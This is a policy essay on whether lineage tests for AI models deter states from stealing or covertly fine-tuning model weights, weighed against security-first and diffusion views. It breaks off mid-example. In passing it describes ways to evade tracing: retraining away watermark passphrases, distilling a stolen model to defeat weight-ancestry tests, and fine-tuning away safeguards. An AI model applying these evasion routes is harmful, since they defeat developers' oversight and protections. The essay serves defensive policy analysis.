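# Whether lineage detection deters states from stealing or covertly fine-tuning AI model weights

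## Model weights, lineage tests and two ways to deter a thief

A large AI model is stored as a file of numbers called weights, which set how strongly each part of the network affects the next. Training adjusts billions of these weights until the model performs well. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Others, including OpenAI and Anthropic, keep the weights of their best models on guarded servers and sell access through an API, which lets customers send questions and get answers without receiving the weights.

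A foreign state might try to steal such a file. Researchers have developed lineage detection, a family of tests that estimate whether one AI model descends from another. If outsiders can recognise a stolen model, perhaps states will be less willing to steal one. Few papers have addressed that possibility directly, and much of the argument for and against it is inferred from older fields such as cyber espionage.

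### What a copy gives the thief

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research organisation RAND, singled out the weights because nearly everything expensive about a model goes into them, including the computing, the data and the refinements to the training method. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, two leading models of 2023. A thief avoids those costs and can run the model or train it further, but still doesn't know how to build its successor, because the weights contain no usable record of the data and methods behind them. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of the most advanced models, therefore goes slightly too far in calling possession of the weights functionally equivalent to having trained the model.

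RAND says a thief needs only two more things to misuse a stolen model. One is computing power to run it, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). At that rate, the money that trained GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The other is the model's architecture, which is how the weights are arranged into a network, and a thief may be able to work that out from the structure of the weights. A state that wants to serve thousands of analysts or hackers at once also needs software that splits the model across many chips, and engineers to keep the system running. Neither is rare, but chips may be the bigger constraint for a country that US export controls cut off from the best ones.

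A thief who steals model weights makes a complete copy and leaves the owner's file intact. The owner can therefore learn of the theft only from indirect traces, such as an unusual login or a very large transfer out of the network. RAND notes that leading models fill terabytes, which makes the transfer easier to spot. The owner also cannot undo the theft, because nobody can prove that every stolen copy is gone.

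### Stealing, fine-tuning and distilling

The word "theft" gets used loosely for several acts that leave different evidence behind.

A state that steals a model's weights may run them unchanged, in which case its copy is identical to the original. Or it may fine-tune the model, which means training it further on material of the state's own, so that it handles military documents better or stops refusing requests that its developer trained it to refuse. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that many safeguards sit in the weights themselves, so a thief could strip them out and redistribute an unrestricted version. Fine-tuning produces a derivative, the general name for a model made from another model's weights, whether by further training, merging with other models, pruning parts away or compression. Fine-tuning can also disguise a stolen model, since it changes both the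 weights and the model's answers.

Covert fine-tuning involves no theft when the holder obtained the weights lawfully. Meta's terms for its downloadable Llama models, for instance, rule out military use, with exceptions that Meta has granted to the United States and some allies. A defence institute in a country without an exception would break the licence if it downloaded Llama and secretly trained it to pick targets. Lineage detection is less useful in such a case. A test might establish that the institute's model descends from Llama, which the institute was free to download, but other evidence would be needed to show that the model was meant for military use.

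Distillation does not touch the weights file. The distiller sends many questions to a stronger model through its API and trains a separate model on the answers. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued an advisory on the practice on September 8, 2026. The advisory named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. The distilled model is an imitation whose quality depends on how many answers the distiller collected and on the model it started from. It is a derivative only in the wider sense that it learned from another model's outputs.

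### What a lineage test does

An investigator who has both models' weights can compare them directly. One who can only query the suspect model can give the same prompts to the suspect, the alleged parent and some unrelated models, then check whether the suspect's answers resemble the parent's more closely than coincidence or shared training data would explain. Either way, the result is an estimate of whether the models are related, and its reliability depends on the method and on how hard someone has worked to hide the parentage. Both approaches require access to the suspect, so the derivative has to surface, meaning that it becomes available to outsiders through release, an API, a sale or an export. If a state runs the model only inside its own ministries and trusted contractors (internal use), outsiders have nothing to test. A positive result also doesn't identify the thief. A company caught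 with a descendant of a stolen model may have carried out the break-in, or may have bought the file from whoever did. Identifying the thief is called attribution, and it requires other evidence, such as intrusion records, intercepted messages or informants.

### Denial, punishment and detection

The standard vocabulary for deterrence comes from *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), by the American political scientist Glenn Snyder. Snyder supposed that a would-be aggressor weighs the value of the objective, the harm the defender's possible responses would do, the probability of each response, and the chance of winning the objective in the face of each. Deterrence by denial works mainly by reducing that last chance, so that the attack is unlikely to succeed. Under deterrence by punishment, the attack may well succeed, but the defender threatens to harm the attacker afterwards.

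Denial means securing the weights well enough that an attempt to steal them will probably fail. RAND grades this security on a five-step scale from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which is meant to stop the best-resourced state operations. Punishment could mean sanctions, criminal charges, retaliation in kind, or a place on the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of foreign parties to which most American exports need a licence.

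Snyder was thinking of armies. Nobody would have needed a forensic test to learn that Soviet divisions had entered West Germany, so his theory of deterrence could assume that the defender would know about an attack and who was behind it. Neither assumption holds for a copied file, so detection needs separate treatment. Thomas Mahnken, Travis Sharp and Grace Kim used the phrase "deterrence by detection" in the title of a 2020 paper on surveillance drones. They argued that states are less likely to try opportunistic aggression if they know that others are watching and can publicise what they see.

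In Snyder's terms, detection raises the probability of a response. It sits between denial and punishment because it changes the attacker's odds, as denial does, but comes after the fact, like punishment, too late to save the secret. Exposure deters only if it hurts the attacker, either directly, through embarrassment and lost customers, or because a penalty follows. Even a perfect test would not deter a government that doesn't mind embarrassment and expects no penalty.

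### From theft to punishment

For lineage detection to deter a state through the threat of punishment, a whole chain has to hold:

1. The derivative surfaces.
2. Someone tests it, and tests it against the right parent.
3. The test identifies the parent with enough confidence for a government to act.
4. Investigators attribute the theft to a particular state or to people working for it.
5. A government punishes that state, at a cost the state actually feels.
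6. The thief expected all this before stealing anything.

The first five are events, and the chance that all five occur is the product of their separate chances, where each is the chance of that step given that the earlier ones have happened. Suppose every step has a four in five chance. That sounds like a rather good detection regime. But

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33,

so the thief escapes punishment about two times in three. Since a thief keeps the copy even when caught, one who simply compares expected gain with expected loss would go ahead unless the penalty were about three times the value of the prize.

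The figure of 0.8 is only an illustration, and in practice the steps are unlikely to have equal probabilities. A state that wants the model for internal use might put the chance of its surfacing at 0.1. With the other four steps still at 0.8, the product drops to about 0.04. A flawless lineage test would raise step 3 from 0.8 to 1 but the product only to about 0.05, so better tests make little difference when the model is unlikely to surface.

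Multiplying five fractions tends to give a small number, so the method may bias this estimate downward. The estimate is too pessimistic in two respects. First, a theft can come to light without any evidence from the model's outputs, through the victim's own logs, a defector or an intercepted conversation, and steps 1 to 3 then drop out. Second, if exposure itself hurts the thief, some of the harm comes before any government has decided to punish it. Both raise the true figure, but nobody knows by how much.

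The sixth condition differs from the others because it concerns what the people planning the theft believe. Deterrence has to work before they act, so it depends on their own estimate of the product. A laboratory that keeps an excellent test secret will not deter thieves with it, though it may catch them. Conversely, planners who overrate the tests may hold back from a theft they would have got away with.

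### The public record of weight theft

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), there was no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025.

RAND had earlier counted one irreversible leak of a model that was then among the world's most capable, and arguably a second. Its examples were Meta's first Llama model, in 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral, in January 2024. The two statements are compatible if a leak doesn't count as a theft. Llama leaked after Meta had shared the weights with approved researchers, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Both leaks seem to have started with people who were allowed to have the weights, and no public evidence suggests that a state was involved.

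The nearest thing to a confirmed theft since then is the breach at Fireworks AI, an American company that runs open models for other businesses. On October 6, 2026, Fireworks found that someone was misusing its internal credentials. According to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), the company at first reported no evidence that customers' models had been accessed. About a month later, with help from outside investigators, it reported that the intruder had reached secrets, datasets and "incomplete model weights" in a limited set of accounts. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) instead quotes the company as saying "incomplete models".

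The Fireworks incident is a poor example of the theft that worries governments. The weights were incomplete, and they were probably customers' variants of models that anyone can download, since Fireworks mostly serves open models. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that Fireworks linked the early October breach to criminals, and describes them as a well-known, financially motivated group. The company said the breaches were part of a wider run of attacks in which hackers hijack access to language models and resell it. Greig also reports that Google's investigators found that the groups behind such attacks mainly sought tokens and credentials. If the hackers took weights too, that may have been incidental.

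States are certainly interested in stealing AI capabilities. Coin Insider's *Beijing-Linked Hackers Stole AI Capabilities From Tech Firms in Year-Long Campaign* reports that the security company CrowdStrike blamed groups linked to China for more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted intrusions against technology firms in the year to March 2026, and described AI capabilities as the most valuable target for intelligence collection. The figure doesn't fully support the headline, because it is a share of intrusions, and an intruder after "AI capabilities" might want source code, research notes or chip designs as easily as weights. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing the weights of a leading model.

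The absence of known cases is weak evidence that no state has stolen model weights. The public record would look much the same if no state had tried, if several had tried and failed, or if one had succeeded and kept the model for internal use. Fireworks took about a month to report that intruders had reached weights on its systems, and an intelligence service would presumably be more careful than a gang looking to resell access. Because no known state theft of weights has gone through every step from surfacing to punishment, real numbers to replace the 0.8s have to come from other kinds of theft.

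## The view that traceability deters states

There is no known case to study, so people who think that lineage tests deter states have to argue from incentives and from other fields. Their argument is roughly that outsiders can trace a stolen model once it appears in public, so a state that minds being caught will keep it hidden. A hidden model is worth less than a public one, and the secret may not last. On this view, a state that expects these problems will find theft less attractive.

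### Losing the power to deny

The claim that states would want to hide a theft comes from Dave Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?*, an undated blog post listing reasons to steal a leading model. Banerjee thought that activists might publish stolen weights out of conviction but that states probably wouldn't, because being known to have stolen a leading American model would harm them diplomatically. Banerjee describes the post as hastily written, and it makes this claim in one sentence without giving any examples.

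Banerjee added that a developer could "easily" recognise its own model if a state released it or served it through an API. One method is to train the model in advance to give a specific response to a secret passphrase. The developer then enters the passphrase into the suspect model and checks for that response, which an unrelated model would be unlikely to give.

"Easily" may be too strong, since a thief can retrain a model to blunt such marks. But the thief can't be sure of having found them all, and there is some evidence that this kind of doubt deters people. Lojack is a hidden radio transmitter for tracking stolen cars, and thieves can't tell from the outside which cars have one. Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt, in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, found that car theft fell sharply where Lojack became available, while other crime hardly changed. NBER's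 *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* puts the fall at 50% in Boston and 35% in Newark. However, a ministry with a copied file doesn't face the same risks as a car thief, who has to drive on public roads and can lose the car if Lojack locates it.

A victim's recognition of its own model doesn't settle much if the accused government can call the victim a liar, so independent tests help. A company caught with a suspicious model would probably claim that it had trained on similar data or, at worst, that it had distilled the American model. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) weakens that excuse with a score, computed from the weights, that separated fine-tuned, merged, pruned and compressed descendants from models that researchers had trained independently or by distillation. The score does not show which of two related models came first, though dated records often could. *Provable Model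 Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) offers a procedure that lets the tester choose in advance what rate of false attributions to tolerate. A foreign ministry would want to know that rate before making an accusation.

Outsiders have already exposed one company's undisclosed parent model within days. In March 2026 the coding company Cursor launched Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from China's Moonshot AI. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), users spotted references to Kimi and pressed Cursor until it confirmed the connection, even though about three quarters of the computing behind the final model had gone into Cursor's own training. This was not a case of theft, since Moonshot's statement, which Willison (2026) reproduced, described an authorised commercial partnership. The users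 also relied on a slip by Cursor rather than a lineage test, and an intelligence service would presumably make fewer slips.

A thief could also run the stolen model in secret, train a second model on its answers, and release only the second one. A test of weight ancestry would then find no relationship, because the second model's weights would not derive from the stolen ones. This would take extra computing, and the second model would probably be worse, but the thief would regain some deniability.

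### What a hidden model is worth

If fear of exposure confines a stolen model to internal use, the thief loses some income, though perhaps not much. Banerjee doubted that a country like Russia could make money from a public API, because it lacks the chips to compete with OpenAI on price. Other governments might pay more than $100 million for a copy, but Banerjee was unsure of this. Each sale would also let more people know about the theft.

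Influence abroad is probably the larger loss. Moonshot released the weights of its Kimi K3 model on July 27, 2026, and anyone can now download it and build on it. Lawfare reports that the Trump administration was considering putting Moonshot on the Entity List and making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations responded with a warning letter. If a state keeps a model inside a ministry, it attracts no foreign developers, and foreign companies have no reason to object when Washington cracks down. The state also can't offer the model to hospitals, factories and schools at home, because any user with a login could test it or pass on its answers.

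Companies with foreign customers also have more to fear from being named than an army research institute that sells nothing abroad would. In July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese laboratories found to have built their models on "theft" (Fedasiuk, 2026, *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*).

Banerjee thought the best reason to steal a model was that its developer had not yet released it and it sped up AI research, such as a future model that made research five times faster. A state could get that benefit entirely in secret, which is a problem for this part of the argument.

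### A secret that has to last

Running a large model in secret takes hackers, engineers, people to maintain the chips, and analysts who use the output and may guess where it comes from. Any of them might defect, boast or get hacked. Suppose the secret has a 10% chance of getting out each year. The chance that it survives ten years is then

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35,

so exposure is nearly twice as likely as not. The 10% is invented, and the sum cuts both ways. At the same rate the secret has an 81% chance of surviving two years, and at the present pace a two-year-old model is well behind the best. The thief may have had most of the benefit before anyone finds out. Late exposure hurts mainly when the state still has something riding on the model's good name, such as a national AI company that it built on the stolen weights.

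The risk of detection grows more over time for a thief who releases a disguised derivative, because the thief can't take back downloaded copies and the tests keep improving. *modelDNA* (2026) counts at least ten papers from 2024 to 2026 that found signs of descent surviving fine-tuning, merging, pruning and compression, and in some cases deliberate rewriting of the weights to hide them. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) goes beyond measuring similarity to infer which model is the parent, using the expectation that a child inherits the parent's improved ability to predict the parent's fine-tuning data. New tests also work on old files, so a company that releases a stolen model in disguise could be exposed by a test that doesn't exist yet. *Training Leaves Traces*, for example, includes a case study of Llama 2, which Meta had released three years earlier.

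That bet arises only if outsiders have the model's weights. If the thief offered the model through an API and then withdrew it, later investigators would have only whatever answers people had saved.

### Deterrence by detection, with drones

In *Deterrence by Detection*, a report for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, Mahnken, Sharp and Kim (2020) worried that China or Russia might seize a piece of allied territory before the United States could react. They proposed keeping 92 long-range surveillance drones on watch in plain sight, half in the western Pacific and half in Europe, at an operating cost of about $1.4 billion a year.

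Two features of the proposal support the case for lineage tests. Mahnken and colleagues argued that detection need not be certain, only likely enough to make the other side's leaders doubt that they would get away with aggression. They also counted damage to reputation as a real harm, separate from military failure. But their drones also give warning, so that troops can move before the territory is lost. A lineage test gives no warning, so only the publicity part of the proposal applies to it.

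Publicity on its own has a poor record of deterring determined states. Trachtenberg's *The Fallacy of “Deterrence by Detection”* (2023) cites a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk that violated the 1972 treaty on missile defences, a Russian cruise missile that violated another treaty, and the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, which Russia launched even though the United States had published an extraordinary amount of intelligence about it. The Philippines has a policy of publicising Chinese harassment of its ships in the South China Sea. The Diplomat's *China’s Pushback Against the Philippines’ Maritime Strategy* (2025) concludes that this exposure has not deterred Beijing, and CSIS's *Proving Ground* reports record Chinese activity in successive years, with 2026 on course to set another record.

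A defender of tracing can answer that deterrence's successes are harder to see than its failures, because a success leaves no event to report. Trachtenberg mentions one possible success, from November 2022, when intelligence that Iran might attack Saudi Arabia or Iraq became public and no attack came, though Iran may never have meant to attack. A better answer is that Russia could not have invaded Ukraine in secret, so it had to accept exposure, while a state with stolen weights can avoid exposure by giving up their public uses. The threat of publicity may therefore change that state's behaviour more than it changed Russia's, though the state would probably hide the model rather than leave the weights alone.

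### Nuclear forensics and the anonymous bomb

Nuclear forensics is the closest technical analogue to lineage testing, because in both cases the material or model itself carries evidence of where it came from. After an explosion, scientists analyse the isotopes in the debris and compare them with samples from known stockpiles. Arms Control Association's *Who Did It?* explains that a match, or a clear mismatch, might show whether the material came from a particular arsenal, and that a supplier who expected to be held responsible might decide not to supply it.

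The best-known study of whether tracing nuclear material would deter anyone is *The Sham of All Fears* (2013), by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press. They asked whether a state could give a nuclear weapon to terrorists and stay anonymous. No such attack has ever happened, so they relied mostly on records of ordinary terrorism and little on isotopes. The database covered more than 18,000 attacks between 1998 and 2008, according to the Wilson Quarterly's *Who's afraid of nuclear terrorism?* (2013).

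Lieber and Press first looked at how often investigators identified the group responsible for an attack. For attacks that killed at most four people, the rate was 40%, according to Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013). For attacks that killed more than 100, it was 73%. For attacks that killed ten or more in the United States or a major ally, it was 97% (36 of 37 cases). They thought it would be easy to trace the group to its sponsor, because a state would trust a bomb only to a group it knew well, most such groups have one or two sponsors, and Pakistan was the only sponsor of terrorism with nuclear weapons or enough material to make one. They concluded that giving a bomb to a terrorist group would invite the same devastating retaliation as dropping it.

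Parts of this argument also apply to stolen models. The list of suspects would be short, because few states have both the hackers to steal from a leading AI laboratory and the chips to make much use of what they took. Slow attribution is also less of a problem, because no government has to respond to a theft of weights within days. In the nuclear case, Baxter (2015) objected in *The False Hope of Nuclear Forensics?* that laboratory results would take at least 21 to 90 days, whereas the median government in a set of major terrorist attacks had retaliated within 12.

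Lineage tests may persuade outsiders more readily than nuclear attribution does. *Nuclear Attribution as Deterrence*, a student thesis from 2006, concluded that nuclear attribution had little deterrent value at the time, but that publicising the methods and letting an international body assess the evidence would increase it. Researchers already publish lineage tests, and a laboratory in India or Switzerland could rerun one on a released model if the American developer let it examine the parent model.

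But the precedent fails on detection, because a nuclear explosion releases fallout that other states can detect from far away. The Soviet Union said nothing about its first test in August 1949, yet Tilden's *Nuclear Forensics and Deterrence* recounts that a routine American flight from Japan to Alaska a few days later led the United States to conclude that it had happened. A data centre running a stolen model produces no fallout, and it draws power and gives off heat just as it would if the model were its owner's own work. Lieber and Press's database contains only attacks that somebody noticed, so their 97% is the chance of finding the culprit once people know an attack has happened.

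In the chain from theft to punishment, that figure belongs to attribution. For the thief who plans internal use, with a 0.1 chance of the model surfacing, raising that one step from 0.8 to 0.97 gives

0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.97 × 0.8 ≈ 0.05.

Using the best rate in the study raises the probability only from 0.04 to 0.05. If the thief released the model and it were certain to surface, the same calculation would give about 0.5. A penalty worth twice the prize would then be enough to deter the theft, but at 0.05 the penalty would have to be worth twenty times the prize. Lieber and Press could assume a penalty that large because they were writing about nuclear war, but sanctions on a few companies are far smaller.

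The Belfer Center's *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* credits investigators' success to phone intercepts, informants, routine detective work and tips from allies, and argues that American attribution does not rest on nuclear forensics at all. If stolen models follow the same pattern, most of the deterrence will come from spies and defectors, and lineage tests will mainly confirm what they report.

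### Confinement as a gain

Defenders of tracing can concede most of this and still claim a benefit, because a thief who has to hide the model gets less out of it. Let *S* be the value of a stolen model in secret use, *P* the extra value of using it publicly, and *C* the cost and risk of the break-in. If tracing rules out public use altogether, it prevents the theft when

*S* < *C* < *S* + *P*.

With *S* at 60, *P* at 40 and *C* at 80, tracing deters a state that would otherwise have stolen the model. If *C* is only 50, the state steals the model anyway and uses it in secret. Tracing therefore deters states that need the public uses to make the theft worthwhile, such as one hoping to launch a national AI company. It does not deter an intelligence agency that only plans to use the model in secret.

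Even when a state does steal a model, the need to keep the theft secret limits how far the model spreads. A state afraid of exposure has a reason not to sell copies to other governments, and a stronger one not to release a version that criminals could download and use without safeguards. This is a large gain for anyone mainly worried about a dangerous model becoming available to everyone, but it does much less to address what the state itself might do, because its hackers and weapons designers can use the model in secret.

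## The view that secret use escapes detection, so security must come first

People who would put security ahead of tracing are thinking of a state that wants a stolen model for its own spies and weapons designers, and so loses little by hiding it. They argue that the most valuable uses of a stolen model are secret, that no penalty can bring the model back, and that governments seldom punish one another for spying. They conclude that the theft itself has to be prevented.

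### Uses that never surface

*Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argued that the theft to worry about is of unreleased models, which a developer is still testing or has built for its own researchers. It predicted that China would use stolen models to strengthen its military, find unknown software flaws and speed up its AI research.

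Very little of that work would reach an outside tester. Intelligence analysts who use a model to sift intercepted messages write reports for their own ministers. A weapons laboratory produces a design. Hackers' malicious code does reach victims' computers abroad, but an investigator who finds it can't prompt the model that wrote it. AI researchers may eventually release a model built with a stolen one's help. But if they trained it from scratch, using better methods developed with the stolen model, its weights don't descend from the stolen weights, and a test of weight ancestry would correctly find no link.

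Stealing the weights also lets the thief avoid the developer's monitoring. Fred Heiding, a security researcher at Harvard, and Chris Inglis, a former US national cyber director, begin their Foreign Affairs article *America's Endangered AI* (2026) with Anthropic's discovery that Chinese operators had used its models to target about 30 companies, agencies and institutions. Anthropic could discover this because the operators were using its service. If they had run a stolen copy on their own servers, Anthropic would have had no record of their requests.

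The use doesn't have to stay secret for long to be valuable, either. With Banerjee's hypothetical model that speeds up AI research fivefold, six months of secret use would produce two and a half years' worth of research. A state short of chips would get less, since its researchers would still need chips to run experiments.

### A loss that no penalty restores

Copied model weights can't be recovered the way an army can retake a province or a court can order a thief to return a painting. The victim's government can impose sanctions, but it can't offer to lift them in exchange for the weights' deletion, because nobody could verify it.

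Once the weights are stolen, the victim's government would lose some trade or cooperation by punishing the thief and would recover nothing. A state considering theft may therefore reasonably expect little more than a protest, which weakens the threat of punishment before the theft happens. The threat is more believable if the government would punish one theft to protect the next model, since the leading laboratories always have a next model. But that still doesn't help with the model already lost, which may be the more important one.

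Heiding and Inglis give an example from before the AI boom. In 2011 the Chinese company Sinovel stole software for controlling wind turbines from American Superconductor, which lost hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue and stock value. Sinovel later sold turbines containing the software to the United States. The damage was not undone even though the stolen software turned up in the victim's own country, and a lineage tester could expect far less access to a secret model.

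### Spying as ordinary business

Governments also punish spying less readily than other hostile acts, because they all do it. Godefrey (2022), a British government analyst writing under a pseudonym in the CIA's journal, argued in *Shape or Deter Cyber Espionage* that governments can't realistically deter one another from spying for national security. An intelligence service that gave up hacking would fail at its job. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a standard reference on how international law applies to cyber operations, concludes that cyber espionage does not generally break that law, although particular methods might. Godefrey thought governments could at best "shape" foreign spying, by making it harder and marking out the kinds they would not tolerate.

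The best-known example of this tolerance is the American reaction to the breach of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's personnel agency. The breach, which came to light in 2015, exposed background checks and other personal information on about 21 million people, along with some five million sets of fingerprints. That June James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, called China the "leading suspect". According to Federal News Network's *U.S. intelligence chief calls China ‘leading suspect’ in OPM breach*, he added that "you have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did" and that American agencies would not have hesitated to do the same. Michael Hayden, who had run both the CIA and the National Security Agency, agreed, saying "shame on us" for failing to protect the files (Wittes, 2015, *Michael Hayden*).

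At a U.S. Senate hearing that September, Senator Joe Manchin asked why the United States had not retaliated for Chinese fighter jets that closely resembled the American F-22 and F-35. Clapper replied that the United States practised cyber espionage too, and cited the saying about people in glass houses. Senator John McCain called this "astounding". Clapper protested that he had not called the thefts good, only something that both countries did. In January 2017, he told senators that the main response to the OPM breach had been to advise the people affected and improve defences, as C4ISRNET's *U.S. intelligence director questioned in Senate over responses to cyberattacks* (2017) reports.

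Uncertainty about the culprit doesn't explain this restraint very well. Admiral Mike Rogers, then head of the National Security Agency, said in June 2015 that attribution was "not the problem it was 10 years ago". Clapper said the ability to deter had not kept pace, partly because officials worried about unintended consequences. If American officials had a good idea who was responsible and still did little, a more accurate test of where a stolen model came from might not change much.

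Unlike OPM's personnel files, model weights usually belong to a private company. Roll Call's *U.S. Likely Won’t Publicly Blame China for OPM Hack* (2015) reported that American officials put economic espionage in a separate category that deserved a forceful response. In remarks published by the Atlantic Council, Robert Knake, a former White House cyber official, said President Obama's red lines covered destructive attacks, theft of intellectual property, and theft of personal information for private gain, but exempted traditional espionage. Knake thought China might have concluded that stealing from Google was bad and stealing from OPM was acceptable.

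A stolen model could fall on either side of that line, depending on how the thief uses it, and the use that is hardest to detect is also the one other governments are most likely to excuse. If a Chinese company sells a chatbot built on stolen weights, the theft is plainly commercial, and outsiders can test the chatbot. If an intelligence agency uses the same weights to read intercepted messages, outsiders have nothing to test, and the agency's government can call the theft ordinary spying.

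But the line has moved since 2015. Godefrey notes that American prosecutors charged Chinese hackers in 2018 with breaking into a US Navy personnel database, which looks like conventional espionage. In April 2021 the United States imposed sanctions on Russia, partly over SolarWinds, an operation in which hackers tampered with a supplier's software to spread through its customers' networks. American and British officials had assessed the operation as intelligence collection. Critics asked how it differed from what Western agencies do, and Godefrey found no clear answer in the official explanations.

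The US government could still declare that it will treat any theft of leading model weights as intolerable, whatever the thief wants them for. Godefrey similarly suggests that a government might call spying on a military network undesirable but expected, while calling the theft of test data from a virology laboratory a trigger for escalation. The declaration would be more convincing if American agencies also refrained from stealing Chinese weights. They would give up fairly little at present, because Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models.

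### The trouble with watching a rival

A better-known proposal for AI deterrence also depends on seeing inside another state's facilities, which is difficult. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expected that if a state tried to dominate its rivals by building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, the rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They argued that fear of sabotage would discourage the attempt, and called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The threat works only if each state knows roughly how far the others have got, so the scheme relies on espionage, supported by transparency and inspections.

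The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold doubted that states could see enough. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he gave four reasons:

- Chips and data centres are the easiest things to count, but progress may come from new algorithms that nobody outside can see.
- A breakthrough may come too quickly for a rival to notice and respond.
- Many laboratories, some with several sites, do the work.
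- Spying on a rival's project may itself provoke a confrontation, especially since the spies might steal the technology as well as report on it.

A state might attack a harmless project if it overestimated its rival, or wait too long to act if it underestimated its rival. Arnold's main example was R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 had needed much less computing than comparable American models, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

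The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* likewise objects that the scheme's red lines are unclear and that states could not monitor them. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defended the scheme against critics by restating that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. That may be true, but a state cannot respond to a rival's lead it does not know about.

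Stolen weights would probably be harder to spot than the projects Arnold had in mind. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, thought that states could probably see much of one another's work for now, because training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips. A thief skips that training and needs only enough chips to run the model. However, lineage investigators have more time than the watchers in MAIM, who must find a project before it succeeds in order to sabotage it.

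MAIM also conflicts with the advice to put security first. Barnett and Scher point out that a regime based on threats of sabotage needs security strong enough to keep out criminals and terrorists, yet weak enough for rival states to see and disrupt each other's work. An intruder with enough access to measure a model's abilities may also be able to copy it. A laboratory that shut out every foreign intelligence service would protect its weights but leave rivals uncertain about its progress, which was Arnold's worry.

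### Security first, and what follows when it fails

In 2015, Clapper said he expected such thefts to continue until the United States could impose some penalty for them, and that "in the meantime, we have to pay more attention to defense". In the earlier sum, tracing removes *P*, the value of using a stolen model publicly, while security raises *C*, the cost and risk of stealing it. A higher *C* discourages even a thief who never meant to use the model publicly.

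The Cipher Brief article recommended that the US government warn AI developers about foreign hacking and help them protect unreleased models. Heiding and Inglis went further and called for binding minimum controls on how the leading laboratories store weights, run training and give staff access. They call the three parts of their plan chips, wires and humans. Manufacturers and cloud companies would track restricted chips, laboratories would watch outgoing data for signs of theft, and no employee could reach the most sensitive weights alone.

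They cite a catalogue of more than 300 severe cases of Chinese cyber espionage and theft of intellectual property between 1995 and 2024, and say that American defences failed in every one. But the catalogue leaves out the attempts that defences stopped, so it can't show how often they work.

The difficulty with relying on security is that it has to keep working. The Cipher Brief article reports that some experts think nobody can currently defend internet-connected systems against states using commercial products and standard practice. And because a theft is irreversible, the thief needs to succeed only once. Suppose that a laboratory's defences stop 95% of attempts and a state tries 20 times. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is

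1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

If the fear of punishment cut the number of attempts to five, the chance would fall to about 0.23. The numbers are invented, and real attempts are not independent, since attackers and defenders both learn from failures. But the example shows why the threat of punishment is useful even when security is good.

Knake made a similar point about OPM. During the Cold War, governments arrested or expelled suspected spies, which officials regarded as an important deterrent. Hackers working in China or Russia don't face that risk, so Knake warned that a reluctance to retaliate would invite more spying, according to SBS's *US avoids blaming China in data theft seen as fair game*. Heiding and Inglis agree that America's limited responses encouraged further theft. They advocate stronger security but don't expect it to be enough, so they also want Washington to declare large-scale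 theft of AI intellectual property a strategic attack and respond with sanctions, tighter export controls, prosecutions and, if necessary, its own cyber operations.

Their reply to the failures of security is an argument for punishment, but punishment doesn't always require a lineage test. A failed break-in leaves no stolen model to test, and the monitoring that Heiding and Inglis propose would give the victim better records of a successful break-in. A lineage test would be most useful when the victim had missed the theft.

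## The view that neither tracing nor security decides much for long

After one laboratory builds a model with a new ability, others usually match it, and some of them publish the weights. A state that fails to steal a model, or is afraid to try, may only have to wait a few months for a similar one. Both of the views above depend on a stolen model giving a state something it couldn't otherwise have.

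Sytsma (2026) set out the economics behind this view in the RAND report *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*. The report is about keeping dangerous AI capabilities away from untrustworthy actors in general, so applying it to states that steal weights takes some inference.

### Falling costs and a growing crowd

In Sytsma's model, each actor compares what a capability is worth to them with what it would cost to acquire. Once a leading laboratory has demonstrated the capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall, because hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. More actors then find it worth acquiring. A control regime will tolerate some of them having it but must keep out the rest, so it has more enforcement to do as their number grows. The outcome ultimately depends on whether enforcement comes to cost more than the regime can sustain.

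To use invented numbers, suppose a capability costs $1 billion to reproduce at first, the cost halves every year, and each halving doubles the number of actors willing to pay. The regime tolerates three of these actors and spends $10 million a year to keep out each of the others.

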